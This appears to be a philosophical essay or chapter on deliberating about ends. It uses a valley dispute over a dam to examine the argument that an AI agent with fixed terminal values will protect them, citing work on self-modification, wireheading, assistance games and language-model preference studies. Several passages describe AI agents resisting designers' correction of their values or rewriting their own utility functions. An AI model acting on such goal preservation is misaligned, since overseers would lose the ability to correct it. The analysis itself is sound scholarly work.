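Tu and Goel found that a stronger pull makes a group's starting draft influence later drafts for longer. If two valleys begin with different drafts but always choose pairs with the same ideals, each round reduces the gap between the drafts, on average, to at most (1 + λ)/2 of its previous size. After ten rounds, at most 0.1% of the gap remains on average if there is no pull, and at most about 5.6% if λ is 0.5. In the long run, though, the pull makes the draft steadier. If people's ideals are spread evenly along the scale, the average distance between the plan and their ideals is about 14% above the minimum when there is no pull, and at most about 6% above it when λ is 0.5.

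Throughout all this, nobody's ideal changes. A farmer who asks for 0.55 still wants 0.9, but someone who heard only his requests could easily think that discussion had changed what he wanted. Support for a proposal can also grow without any ideal changing. In the model in *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020), people join large coalitions behind proposals they like less than others, as long as they prefer them to the status quo. So it matters whether a study asks people privately about their ends or only records which plan they support.

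In the model, what the scale measures also cannot change. Once the river group understands a living river as one where native creatures can breed, its members may care more about the season in which the farmers pump than about how much water they take. A scale of amounts cannot represent that change.

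## The argument that an agent with fixed terminal values will not revise them

In the simulated bargains, nobody's ideal changes, because the model provides no way to change it. Some writers on artificial intelligence make the stronger claim that an advanced agent able to rewrite its own terminal values would usually choose not to. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. Bostrom (2012) gave a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* and called the tendency goal-content integrity (more plainly, goal preservation).

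### The argument and a short proof

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent judges every act by how well it expects the results to serve its present terminal values.
2. Changing those values, or letting someone else change them, is an act like any other.
3. A later version of the agent with different values would make some choices that serve the present values less well.
4. So the agent has a reason to keep its present values and to stop others from changing them.

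Bostrom applied this only to final goals. An agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, just as the farmers signed up for the pond once their lawyer told them a campaign would probably fail. He also thought goal preservation may matter more to software than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy if the others have the same goals.

A short proof supports the third premise. Let U be the agent's present utility function, covering gambles as well as certain outcomes, and let V be another function that puts some pair in the opposite order:

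U(x) > U(y), but V(y) > V(x)

Given a choice between x and y, the agent picks x if it has kept U and y if it has adopted V. Adopting V therefore lowers the value of the outcome under U by U(x) − U(y). Where U and V agree, the agent makes the same choice either way and loses nothing. The argument is the same with more options, because an agent guided by U already picks whichever one U ranks highest. Adopting V is therefore never better under U and sometimes worse.

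Suppose each side in the valley were an agent of this kind, and its numbers from March recorded everything it ultimately wanted. An agent that foresaw that the talks would lead to the pond would expect 4 from them and 5 from tossing the coin now. Both agents should therefore cancel the talks and toss the coin. People may dispute whether the old values deserve this authority, but they have it under the first premise.

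The reason to avoid change can be outweighed, even by the agent's present values. In the survey version of the talks, the biologist's report on the salmon raises the river group's prospects from 5 to 6.5 if its values stay the same. But suppose there is also a probability q that the talks will leave the group wanting the pond whether or not the salmon live. It would then take the pond regardless, which is worth only 4 by its present values. The talks are worth

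6.5(1 − q) + 4q = 6.5 − 2.5q

This is more than 5 if q is below 0.6. An agent with fixed values might accept a considerable risk of having those values changed in order to learn the facts, although it would rather get the biologist's report by post.

The argument also doesn't establish how strongly a typical agent would resist change. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose, and found a bias towards keeping those desires. Gallow later explained that a bias here means only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if it picked among its options at random. With ten options, an 11% probability would count as a bias, because picking at random gives each option 10%.

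### Present values or future ones

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined the first premise more closely. In its example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. It discovers that the text interface also accepts a command that changes its utility function, so that every situation gets the top score of 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

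A hedonistic agent scores each future situation by the values it will have then, so it types the command and stops caring about chess. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present values but does not realise that new values would change its later moves, so it is indifferent to the command and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent uses its present values and also predicts how a changed version of itself would play. It does not type the command, because a version that was satisfied with any position would lose games.

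Let u₁ be the utility function the agent starts with, u₂ the one it has after its first act, and so on. Let h₁ be everything that has happened by the end of the first step, h₂ by the end of the second, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

and the realistic agent maximises the expected value of

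u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible total by making every later function return 1, whatever happens in the world. The realistic agent cannot raise its total that way, because every term uses u₁.

The three agents would make different decisions about the talks in the valley:

| Agent | Values used to predict its later choice | Values used to score the result | Talks | Coin toss now |
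|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | New | 8 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | New | Present | 4 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent would join the talks without having been persuaded of anything about rivers. It would rather have a hypnotist make it assign a value of 10 to a deadlock in court.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts by choosing optimally will only modify itself in ways that keep its choices optimal by its initial utility function, such as making its code faster. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only when they expect to gain by it. The later proof also covers agents that make changes they expect to be neither better nor worse. But Everitt and colleagues admitted it was nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by its initial utility function, since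 that is what it maximises.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the conditions the result requires. The agent must have a model of the world and score future scenarios by its present utility function. It must predict how modifying itself would affect its later behaviour, and its utility function must not favour self-modification. Some learning systems do not meet these conditions. A model-free system, for instance, learns which actions have been rewarded without predicting their consequences. Whether an agent preserves its goals therefore depends on how it plans as well as on how intelligent it is.

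An agent's resistance to revising its values can also defeat its designers' plans. If they give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they intend the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning. Designers might avoid this by giving the agent fixed values that it is uncertain about.

### Whether a better end could win the agent over

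Müller and Cannon (2021) objected to this argument that a system that reasons better than people in every domain must also reason better about ethics, so it should see what is wrong with turning everyone into paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied by imagining a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its current goal is nearly always better.

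The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent could not move beyond paperclips to something better. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found an aim that was worthier by some deeper standard.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the first premise true by definition. Whatever an agent does, Häggström can say that it was serving a deeper, unchanged goal, much as a choice theorist can say that the river group wanted the pond all along. We can then infer from the argument how an agent with fixed terminal values would behave, but not whether any particular agent has them.

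The argument also doesn't show that reasoning about ends is irrational. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means, and he deliberately avoided any claim about rationality in a fuller sense. He mentioned Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Richardson could accept all this and still say that an agent that only finds means lacks an ability people have.

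Bostrom and Häggström both noticed that people are more flexible than such an agent. Bostrom thought we often let our values drift because we don't know exactly what they are, but he allowed that we sometimes change them knowingly. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Häggström suggested that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. That may be true of someone who keeps taking up new causes, but it doesn't describe the river group well. Its members changed their wording because they noticed something they already cared about.

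An agent's present values may also give it reason to change them. In Bostrom's example, it might have a final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. It might also delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part would hardly ever affect a decision.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help an agent with several goals achieve one of them without helping it achieve the whole set. The same is true of preserving a goal. An agent that wants both an untouched river and a compassionate character may serve the second goal by dropping the first. The short proof applies only if U includes everything the agent cares about, and even then it doesn't show that the agent will keep each goal within U.

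### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent is irrational if it drops a goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom appeal only to means-rationality. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take a required means to any goal it has.

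A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, does not press the button and never finishes the wall. Southan and colleagues would conclude that she is never irrational, because on the first day she does what her goal requires and on the second day she no longer has the goal. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she will not get one unless she keeps the goal.

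Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means you need later. Marian would have made a mistake if she had thrown away her only brush on the first evening. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian no longer has the goal of finishing the wall when she leaves it unfinished, she has not failed to achieve any goal she still has.

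It is hard to see why the goal should be an exception. On the first day Marian wants the wall to be blue, which is different from wanting never to fail at a goal she has at the time. The member of the river group who wants the river to flourish after her death might leave money in her will for its care. She will have no goals when the money is spent, but the will is still a sensible means to what she wants now. If she tore it up while still wanting the river to flourish, she would be making a mistake about means. Southan and colleagues could reply that people's goals somehow outlast them, but Marian's goal on the first day was also about a time when she might not have it.

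Other commenters suspected that the objection applied only to short-sighted agents, which count only the paperclips they can make now. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant and that the disagreement might be about what it is to have a goal. Southan seems right. If a goal is an intention that binds the agent only while the agent has it, the agent can drop it without breaking any rule. But if a terminal value ranks whole futures, including those in which the agent has stopped caring, the agent can use it to evaluate the consequences of dropping it. The realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' proof have terminal values that rank whole futures, so the objection does not affect the proof.

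The objection does show that goal preservation needs more than the rule that agents should take the means to their ends. Southan and colleagues did not predict that artificial agents would drop their goals. One commenter argued that people will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible and said the paper had a narrow target.

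### When others reward the change

The short proof compares the choices an agent would make with U and with V from the same set of options. But if other agents can see its values and respond to them, having V may give it better options than having U. Everitt and colleagues excluded this by assuming that what an agent observes never depends on how it has modified itself. Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for it. An agent might make itself want revenge, even when revenge would harm it, to deter attacks. Or it might make keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will make deals with it.

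In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful agent that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser adopts the same goal, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that an agent following functional decision theory, a newer and disputed account of rational choice, might refuse, because that theory is partly meant to protect agents against blackmail.

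Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function better than keeping it would. It must care how others will treat it, and they must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

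Suppose that two agents with the numbers from March are deadlocked in the valley, which is worth 0 to each. Both would prefer the coin toss, worth 5, but neither can trust a loser to honour it. Each can rewrite its values while the other watches. If u₁ now stands for the farmers' values and u₂ for the river group's, they can both adopt the joint function

W = u₁ + u₂

This is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, and it ranks "dam" and "no works" joint first at 10. Both agents are now indifferent between the two, so they toss a coin. The loser does not want to go to court, because that would reduce W from 10 to 0. Measured by each agent's old values, its expected payoff has risen from 0 to 5.

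The two agents have to change together. If the river group's agent adopted W first, the farmers' agent could insist on the dam and get the full 10 without changing. The river group's agent would give way, because W ranks the dam above deadlock. Each agent must also be sure that the other will not change back. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which an agent that has changed its values searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that would restore the old ones.

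An agent strong enough to get its way alone has no reason to change its values in exchange for better treatment from others, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its original ones. They expect agents competing fiercely with many equals to give up nearly all of their original values and adopt whatever values make others treat them well.

An agreement of this kind can look like a deep compromise and may even last longer. After the talks, the farmers would still give up the pond for a 90% chance of the dam. If the coin toss had selected no works, an agent guided by W would refuse the same gamble, because no works scores 10 and the gamble scores 0.9 × 10 = 9.

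But the two agents have made a bargain. Each adopted W because doing so served its old values, and it would have adopted any other function that served them equally well. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser did not discover anything about ecosystems that made them worth preserving. If its captor had valued thumbtacks instead, it would have come to value thumbtacks in exchange for the same number of paperclips.

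The river group's members had reasons that concerned the river. Their wording about flow would have conflicted with their pride in the weir even if the farmers had left. Their later choice of a version that allowed the pump did depend on the farmers, but they made it out of regard for their neighbours. They would not have dropped an end they still believed in to get a better deal. If the farmers' agent left the valley before the treaty, the river group's agent could get the outcome with no works, which it values at 10, and would have no reason to adopt W.

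## Kinds of fixed value that leave something to specify

The two agents that made the treaty in the valley began with a number for every outcome. Writers who discuss fixed terminal values often have an agent like this in mind, but an agent's values can be fixed and still leave it a good deal to work out. Four cases need separate treatment:

- The agent has a complete ranking of all outcomes.
- It has a vague end, such as "a living river", and nobody has settled what counts as one.
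- It aims to do whatever is in fact good.
- It aims to give certain people what they want, and has to learn from them what that is.

In every case, nothing anyone says to the agent changes the value itself. All four agents can still use new facts, since even an agent with a complete ranking needs to know which act leads to which outcome. They differ in what they could gain from discussion besides facts.

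| What is fixed | What it can learn | Can it specify an end? | Can it revise an end? | Can it make a deep compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete ranking | What each act leads to | No | No | No, only a bargain |
| A vague end | What each act leads to | Yes | No | Partly, by choosing between versions of its end |
| Doing what is good | Also what is good | Yes, its concrete goals | Yes, its concrete goals | Only where the good leaves a choice open |
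| Doing what certain people want | Also what they want | Only as they do | Only as they do | No, but it can help them make one |

### When a complete ranking stops being complete

An agent that has already ranked every pair of outcomes has no preferences left for a more definite end to specify. If it valued the pond at 4 in March, knowing all the facts, it will value it at 4 in June. But it ranks outcomes as it describes them, and its descriptions depend on its ontology, which is its model of what exists and how those things behave. When that model changes, the agent may face what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis.

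Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It has to restate its goal in the new terms before it can plan.

De Blanc worked through a smaller case, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. Its utility function covers only the old four, so the function has to be translated to apply to the new five.

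De Blanc's method gives each new place s a probability of corresponding to each old place t. The new utility of s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U′(s) = Σₜ P(t | s) U(t)

To find the probabilities, a program searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The predictions concerned where each step would take the agent and what it would see. The best of ten runs gave this result, with the places numbered from the left:

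| New place | Old place it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, so the agent goes there, which seems correct.

The problem is harder if the goal was to stand at the third of the four places, two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, place 3 is two steps from the left end and place 4 is one step from the right. De Blanc's map gives place 3 a utility of about 0.5 and place 4 a utility of 1, so the agent would go to place 4. That would be the wrong place if its designers had wanted it two steps from a door on the left. The old goal doesn't determine which place is right, because both descriptions used to fit the same place.

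The same thing could happen in the valley. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by how much water is in the river, which its model treats as the water between the banks. It then learns that a good deal of water also flows through the gravel below, where the farmers could sink a well. It could count that water as part of the river or leave it out, and either choice agrees with all its earlier rankings. So the agent now has something to specify, though it seemed to have nothing before. The argument for goal preservation doesn't help it choose, because that argument judges a change by the agent's present utility function, which doesn't yet cover descriptions that include the water in the gravel.

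De Blanc's procedure is a little like Richardson's test of fit, because it keeps as much of the old structure as it can. But it matches only the agent's movements and what it sees, and ignores why anybody wanted the agent at the third place, whereas the river group could ask its members why they had wanted the water left alone. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

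Designers could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a signal to the agent is only a proxy for it. Designers could also fix a translation rule before turning the agent on, but the agent's ranking would then stay complete only for the models of the world they had thought to include.

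### A vague end

An agent whose fixed end is "a living river" can specify it by adding that native creatures must be able to breed there. The agent can't replace or loosen that end, so if it began with "leave the river untouched", it could never accept pumping in January.

Goal preservation doesn't prevent an agent from making its ends more specific. Suppose the agent prefers any living river to any dead one, but has no preference between a river with salmon and a river with otters. If it adopts a more definite end that keeps all its old preferences and adds new ones, it will never choose an option that its old end ranked below another available one, so it loses nothing by its old standard.

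Some decision theorists think a rational agent can't have such gaps, because a trader could exploit them. The agent might swap a salmon river for an otter river, then swap that for a salmon river slightly worse than the one it started with. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) endorse the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the agent can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. This seems enough to show that an agent can have a vague end without being foolish.

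It is less clear what would lead the agent to choose one version of its end over another. The river group relied on its pride in removing the weir and on its regard for the farmers. An agent that wants only a living river has neither. It could toss a coin, or it could bargain by offering to count a pumped river as living if the farmers gave it something in return. If it also had some fixed regard for its neighbours, it could choose the version that suited them, which is close to what the river group did in the deep compromise. It still could not do what the farmers did, because they gave up their end of keeping every field dry.

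People who treat a commitment as beyond question can be in a similar position. Orthodox Jews do not debate whether to keep the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids work, but rabbis have argued for centuries about what counts as work. Electricity gave them a problem much like de Blanc's, since the old rules concerned acts like lighting fires and building. Most Orthodox authorities forbade switching on a light, but for different reasons. Some held that a glowing filament was a kind of fire, and others that closing a circuit was a kind of building.

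However, a person who won't question something today may question it next year, as people do when they lose or find a faith. The refusal may also rest on reasons. A man who has stopped drinking may refuse to discuss whether one glass would hurt, because he knows how badly he reasons about it at parties. He could explain this to a friend, and he might change his policy if it stopped being true. Most people with such commitments also have many other ends they are willing to reconsider. An agent whose only end is permanently fixed has none it can reconsider, however vague that end is.

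### An aim to do what is good

*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers a proposal to build artificial moral agents, which would share our values because the same moral standards would govern their behaviour and ours. It doubts that anyone can build them soon, and warns that their values might still differ from ours. One could design such an agent with the fixed aim of doing whatever is in fact good. Arguments could then change all its concrete goals while that aim stayed the same. For example, it might protect the river's flow at first, then the fish, and finally the farmers' kitchens.

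If the facts about what is good do not depend on the agent, then the agent is inquiring into those facts, and a choice theorist can describe the arguments it hears as she described the biologist's survey. The agent would want to hear a good argument about rivers, but it would refuse to visit a hypnotist, because being hypnotised into loving ponds is no evidence that ponds are good.

But the agent may also be specifying an end. If a living river is part of what is good, and not only a means to it, an agent that learns this has a more definite idea of its own aim. One step in an argument can therefore be both a discovery and a specification. When the good leaves a question open, as Richardson thought morality sometimes does, the agent has no further fact to discover. It can still specify its end by settling the question with the people concerned, partly out of regard for them.

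This case also weakens the general claim that agents with fixed values can't deliberate about ends. If Häggström can say that a paperclip maximiser that changes its mind has a deeper goal, we can say that the river group's members have a fixed aim of wanting whatever is worth wanting. Values that are fixed only in this sense are compatible with everything Richardson described.

### Learning what other people want

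An agent can also have a fixed aim whose content depends on what other people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this as a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, but both start out knowing how likely each possible value is, and the robot can learn more by watching what the person does.

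Suppose the river group has an assistant that must choose between the pond and the coin toss. The pond is worth 4 to the members if they care about the flow and 8 if they care about breeding. The coin toss is worth 5 either way, and the assistant thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If it takes the pond at once, it can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. If it asks first, it will take the pond if they care about breeding and the coin toss otherwise, and can expect 6.5, as the members could from the biologist's survey. So it asks, and it would have asked for the same reason if the members might have wanted a car park. The answer may change its concrete goal completely, but the assistant has only learned a fact about the members.

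Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Recent work such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still treats the person's objective as private information for the assistant to learn.

In the 2016 definition θ never changes, which causes trouble when people revise their ends. If the members value the pond at 4 in March and 8 in June, the assistant has to conclude that one θ lay behind both answers and that at least one answer was misleading. This is close to claiming that they had wanted the pond all along. If the members have not yet decided what a living river is, there may be no θ to find. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system. An assistant that asked leading questions could therefore help create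 the answer it was looking for. Designers who judged the assistant only by whether people got what they said they wanted could not tell whether it had respected the members or talked them into their answer.

Serving several people brings back the problems of social choice. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems apply, and that people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. In the game they analysed, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. The first stage discourages lying, because a person who pretends to like a bad option has to choose it. But the robot still only adds up payoffs, so the farmers and the river group would have to make any deep compromise themselves.

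### Beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target for AI systems at all. They call the usual approach "preferentist". Its proponents model people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treat doing so as the standard of rationality, and want AI systems to satisfy one person's preferences or several people's combined. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person judges the options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty, works out how those judgements compare in the case at hand, if she can, and then acts. She can use expected utility theory to work out how to satisfy her preferences, but not to decide which ones to have. Richardson makes a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysis.

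They also distinguish two ways preferences change. People may learn facts or reflect, and an assistant could then aim at what they would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Or people's values may really change, through drift, choice or some transforming experience, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the new preferences are more rational. The river group's change does not fit neatly into either category. It came from reflection, but reflection ruled out only the version about flow and left several others possible. An assistant that tried to predict what the members would want after more thought might find no single answer.

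Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving an AI system the norms of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those norms. In effect, this gives the system a vague end that people then specify together. This use of vagueness is promising, but somebody must still decide who takes part and what happens when the participants can't agree.

Several later papers build on the proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, and *Position* (2026) places the proposal among criticisms of averaging people's judgements. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that common training methods fix the target when researchers collect the data, although people and societies keep changing. The data may poorly reflect people's preferences even at that time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI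 Alignment* (2026) notes that many datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which people choose the less absurd of two replies.

On the other side, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) defends preferences against the charge that they are too unstable to use. It argues that some, such as a liking for short answers, are fairly stable and others ought to vary with the situation, so the remedy is to model them better. This is a fair answer to the charge, but an assistant that tracked every change in what a person wanted would still need some way to tell changes for the better from those produced by skilled persuasion.

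### Whether language models have stable preferences

Present AI systems may not have fixed values of any of these kinds. The best-known evidence that language models have orderly preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. Random choices would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

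Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences, as we would expect from the argument for goal preservation. But disliking a described change is different from acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that models actively resist such changes.

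Fitting a utility function to a set of choices is fairly easy, so critics have tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned 100 of the outcomes into seven-step ladders, in which each step has more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. If someone prefers a river with some trout to a new road, she should also prefer a river with more trout to the road. The models compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. Across 16 model configurations, a higher step never did worse than a lower one in an average of 59.5% of comparisons, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and most choices moved in a consistent direction. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one about 97% of the time, so they had not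 simply misunderstood the ladders.

The preferences a model expresses also depend on the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes with no particular task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no particular task. The models may have been guessing what a school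 essay ought to say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate such guesses from changes in preference.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because a model can state a preference without acting on it. When models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences (correlation −0.67). The trend was weaker after the researchers removed six models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, and on work tasks a similar correction left no clear trend. The models also preferred shorter versions of tedious jobs, such as putting words in alphabetical order, which is hard to explain as something their developers wanted.

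Even a stable preference may have little effect on other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to get better work out of models by offering outcomes the models preferred, and found no reliable effect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used models' medical diagnoses to infer how the models weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them described their own trade-offs poorly. That would be a handicap in any discussion of ends, because participants need to know what the others are trying to achieve.

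The newest models are steadier on some tests. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, which is cautious, while GPT-5.6 switched almost exactly at the gamble's expected value of 10. Rewording the question hardly moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it moved Claude Opus 5 much more. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steady because they calculate the expected value. If so, the steadiness comes from a method and is weak evidence that the models want tokens.

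They also found something that resembles a commitment beyond question. In some scenarios, the bad outcome closed a bridge or led the authorities to seize a bank, and models that avoided it kept doing so however the researchers reworded the prompt. When the bad outcome was only a lower number, the models' choices shifted much more with the wording.

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey about paying for cleaner water and tested whether their answers fit economic theory. One prediction is that people will pay more for a larger improvement, a test that the respondents in Sen's bird survey failed. The two newest models passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score, and two older models failed the most basic one.

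These results fit a vague end better than a complete ranking. The models' broad priorities are fairly stable, but the finer ones depend on the setting. Developers can also change these priorities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) retrained an open model to have a chosen tolerance for risk, and its choices closely matched the target.

Retraining a model is different from persuading it. These experiments came closest to testing deliberation when Ajayi and colleagues compared models that reasoned before choosing with models that did not. With reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model kept the order of the ladders 58.2% of the time, up from 25.3%, and the two larger ones also improved, though one model from another developer got worse. GPT-5.4 improved much less on religion than on the survival of species. Reasoning may have helped the models apply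 priorities they already had. To test whether reasoning can change those priorities, a researcher could give a model an argument like the river group's about the weir, then ask it in a new conversation about rivers the argument didn't mention. But a model that keeps no memory between conversations would not retain the argument unless the researcher had also trained it on the discussion.

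## Deliberating with a party that will not revise its ends

In the deep compromise over the pond, both sides changed some of their ends. Suppose instead that only the river group is willing to change its ends. The farmers might be an agent with fixed terminal values, which would have reason to protect those values, or they might just be stubborn. They come to every meeting and listen politely, but they still want the dam.

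### How the river group could talk itself into a dam

The river group begins with the version of its end under which native creatures must be able to breed in each stretch of the river. The farmers' spokesman asks whether it would be enough if they bred somewhere in the river. A month later, he asks whether a reservoir full of trout wouldn't count as part of the river. Each time, the members think the new wording fits almost as well as the last, and they accept it because their neighbours' houses flood. By June the members value the dam at 8, up from 0 in March. They still value the option of no works at 10, and the farmers' values haven't changed.

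| Option | Farmers | River group, by its March values | River group, by its June values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between dam and no works | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Dam | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Nash's solution is now the dam, because the product of the two sides' gains is 10 × 8 = 80, compared with 5 × 9 = 45 for the coin toss. Adding the utilities with equal weights also favours the dam, by 18 to 14. Yet the river group would do better with the coin toss by both its March and its June values. It now gives way under both formulas because it has come to object less to the dam.

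The farmers have got what they wanted from the start, though a reporter who heard both sides praise the dam might call this a consensus. That alone doesn't make it a bad result. If the members had found good reasons to think that a wall doesn't harm a river, they would have been right to change their minds, whatever the farmers did. But they settled several close questions out of regard for the farmers, who were making no such allowance for them.

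Small allowances add up when only one side makes them. Suppose the river group and the farmers start at opposite ends of a line. If each moves a quarter of the remaining distance towards the other at every meeting, they approach the midpoint. If only the river group moves, it covers about 90% of the distance to the farmers' position in eight meetings.

### The advantage of being unable to give way

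In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why a bargainer might want to be unable to concede, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he will refuse. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, and cannot get the buyer released from the bet, she has to accept that price.

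The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment. Schelling described union officials who convince their members that any negotiator who settles for much less than $2 an hour must be incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their jobs if they accepted less. The farmers' spokesman could do the same by telling every household that a pond would be a betrayal.

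Fixed ends alone do not give the farmers this advantage. They value the pond at 4 and deadlock at 0, so they would accept the pond if they were sure the river group would agree to nothing else. Schelling's buyer wanted the house for the same reasons before and after the bet. A party can therefore hold its ends fixed and be flexible about terms, or the other way round. For example, the river group could forbid its delegates to agree to any wall across the river while its members kept thinking about what a living river is.

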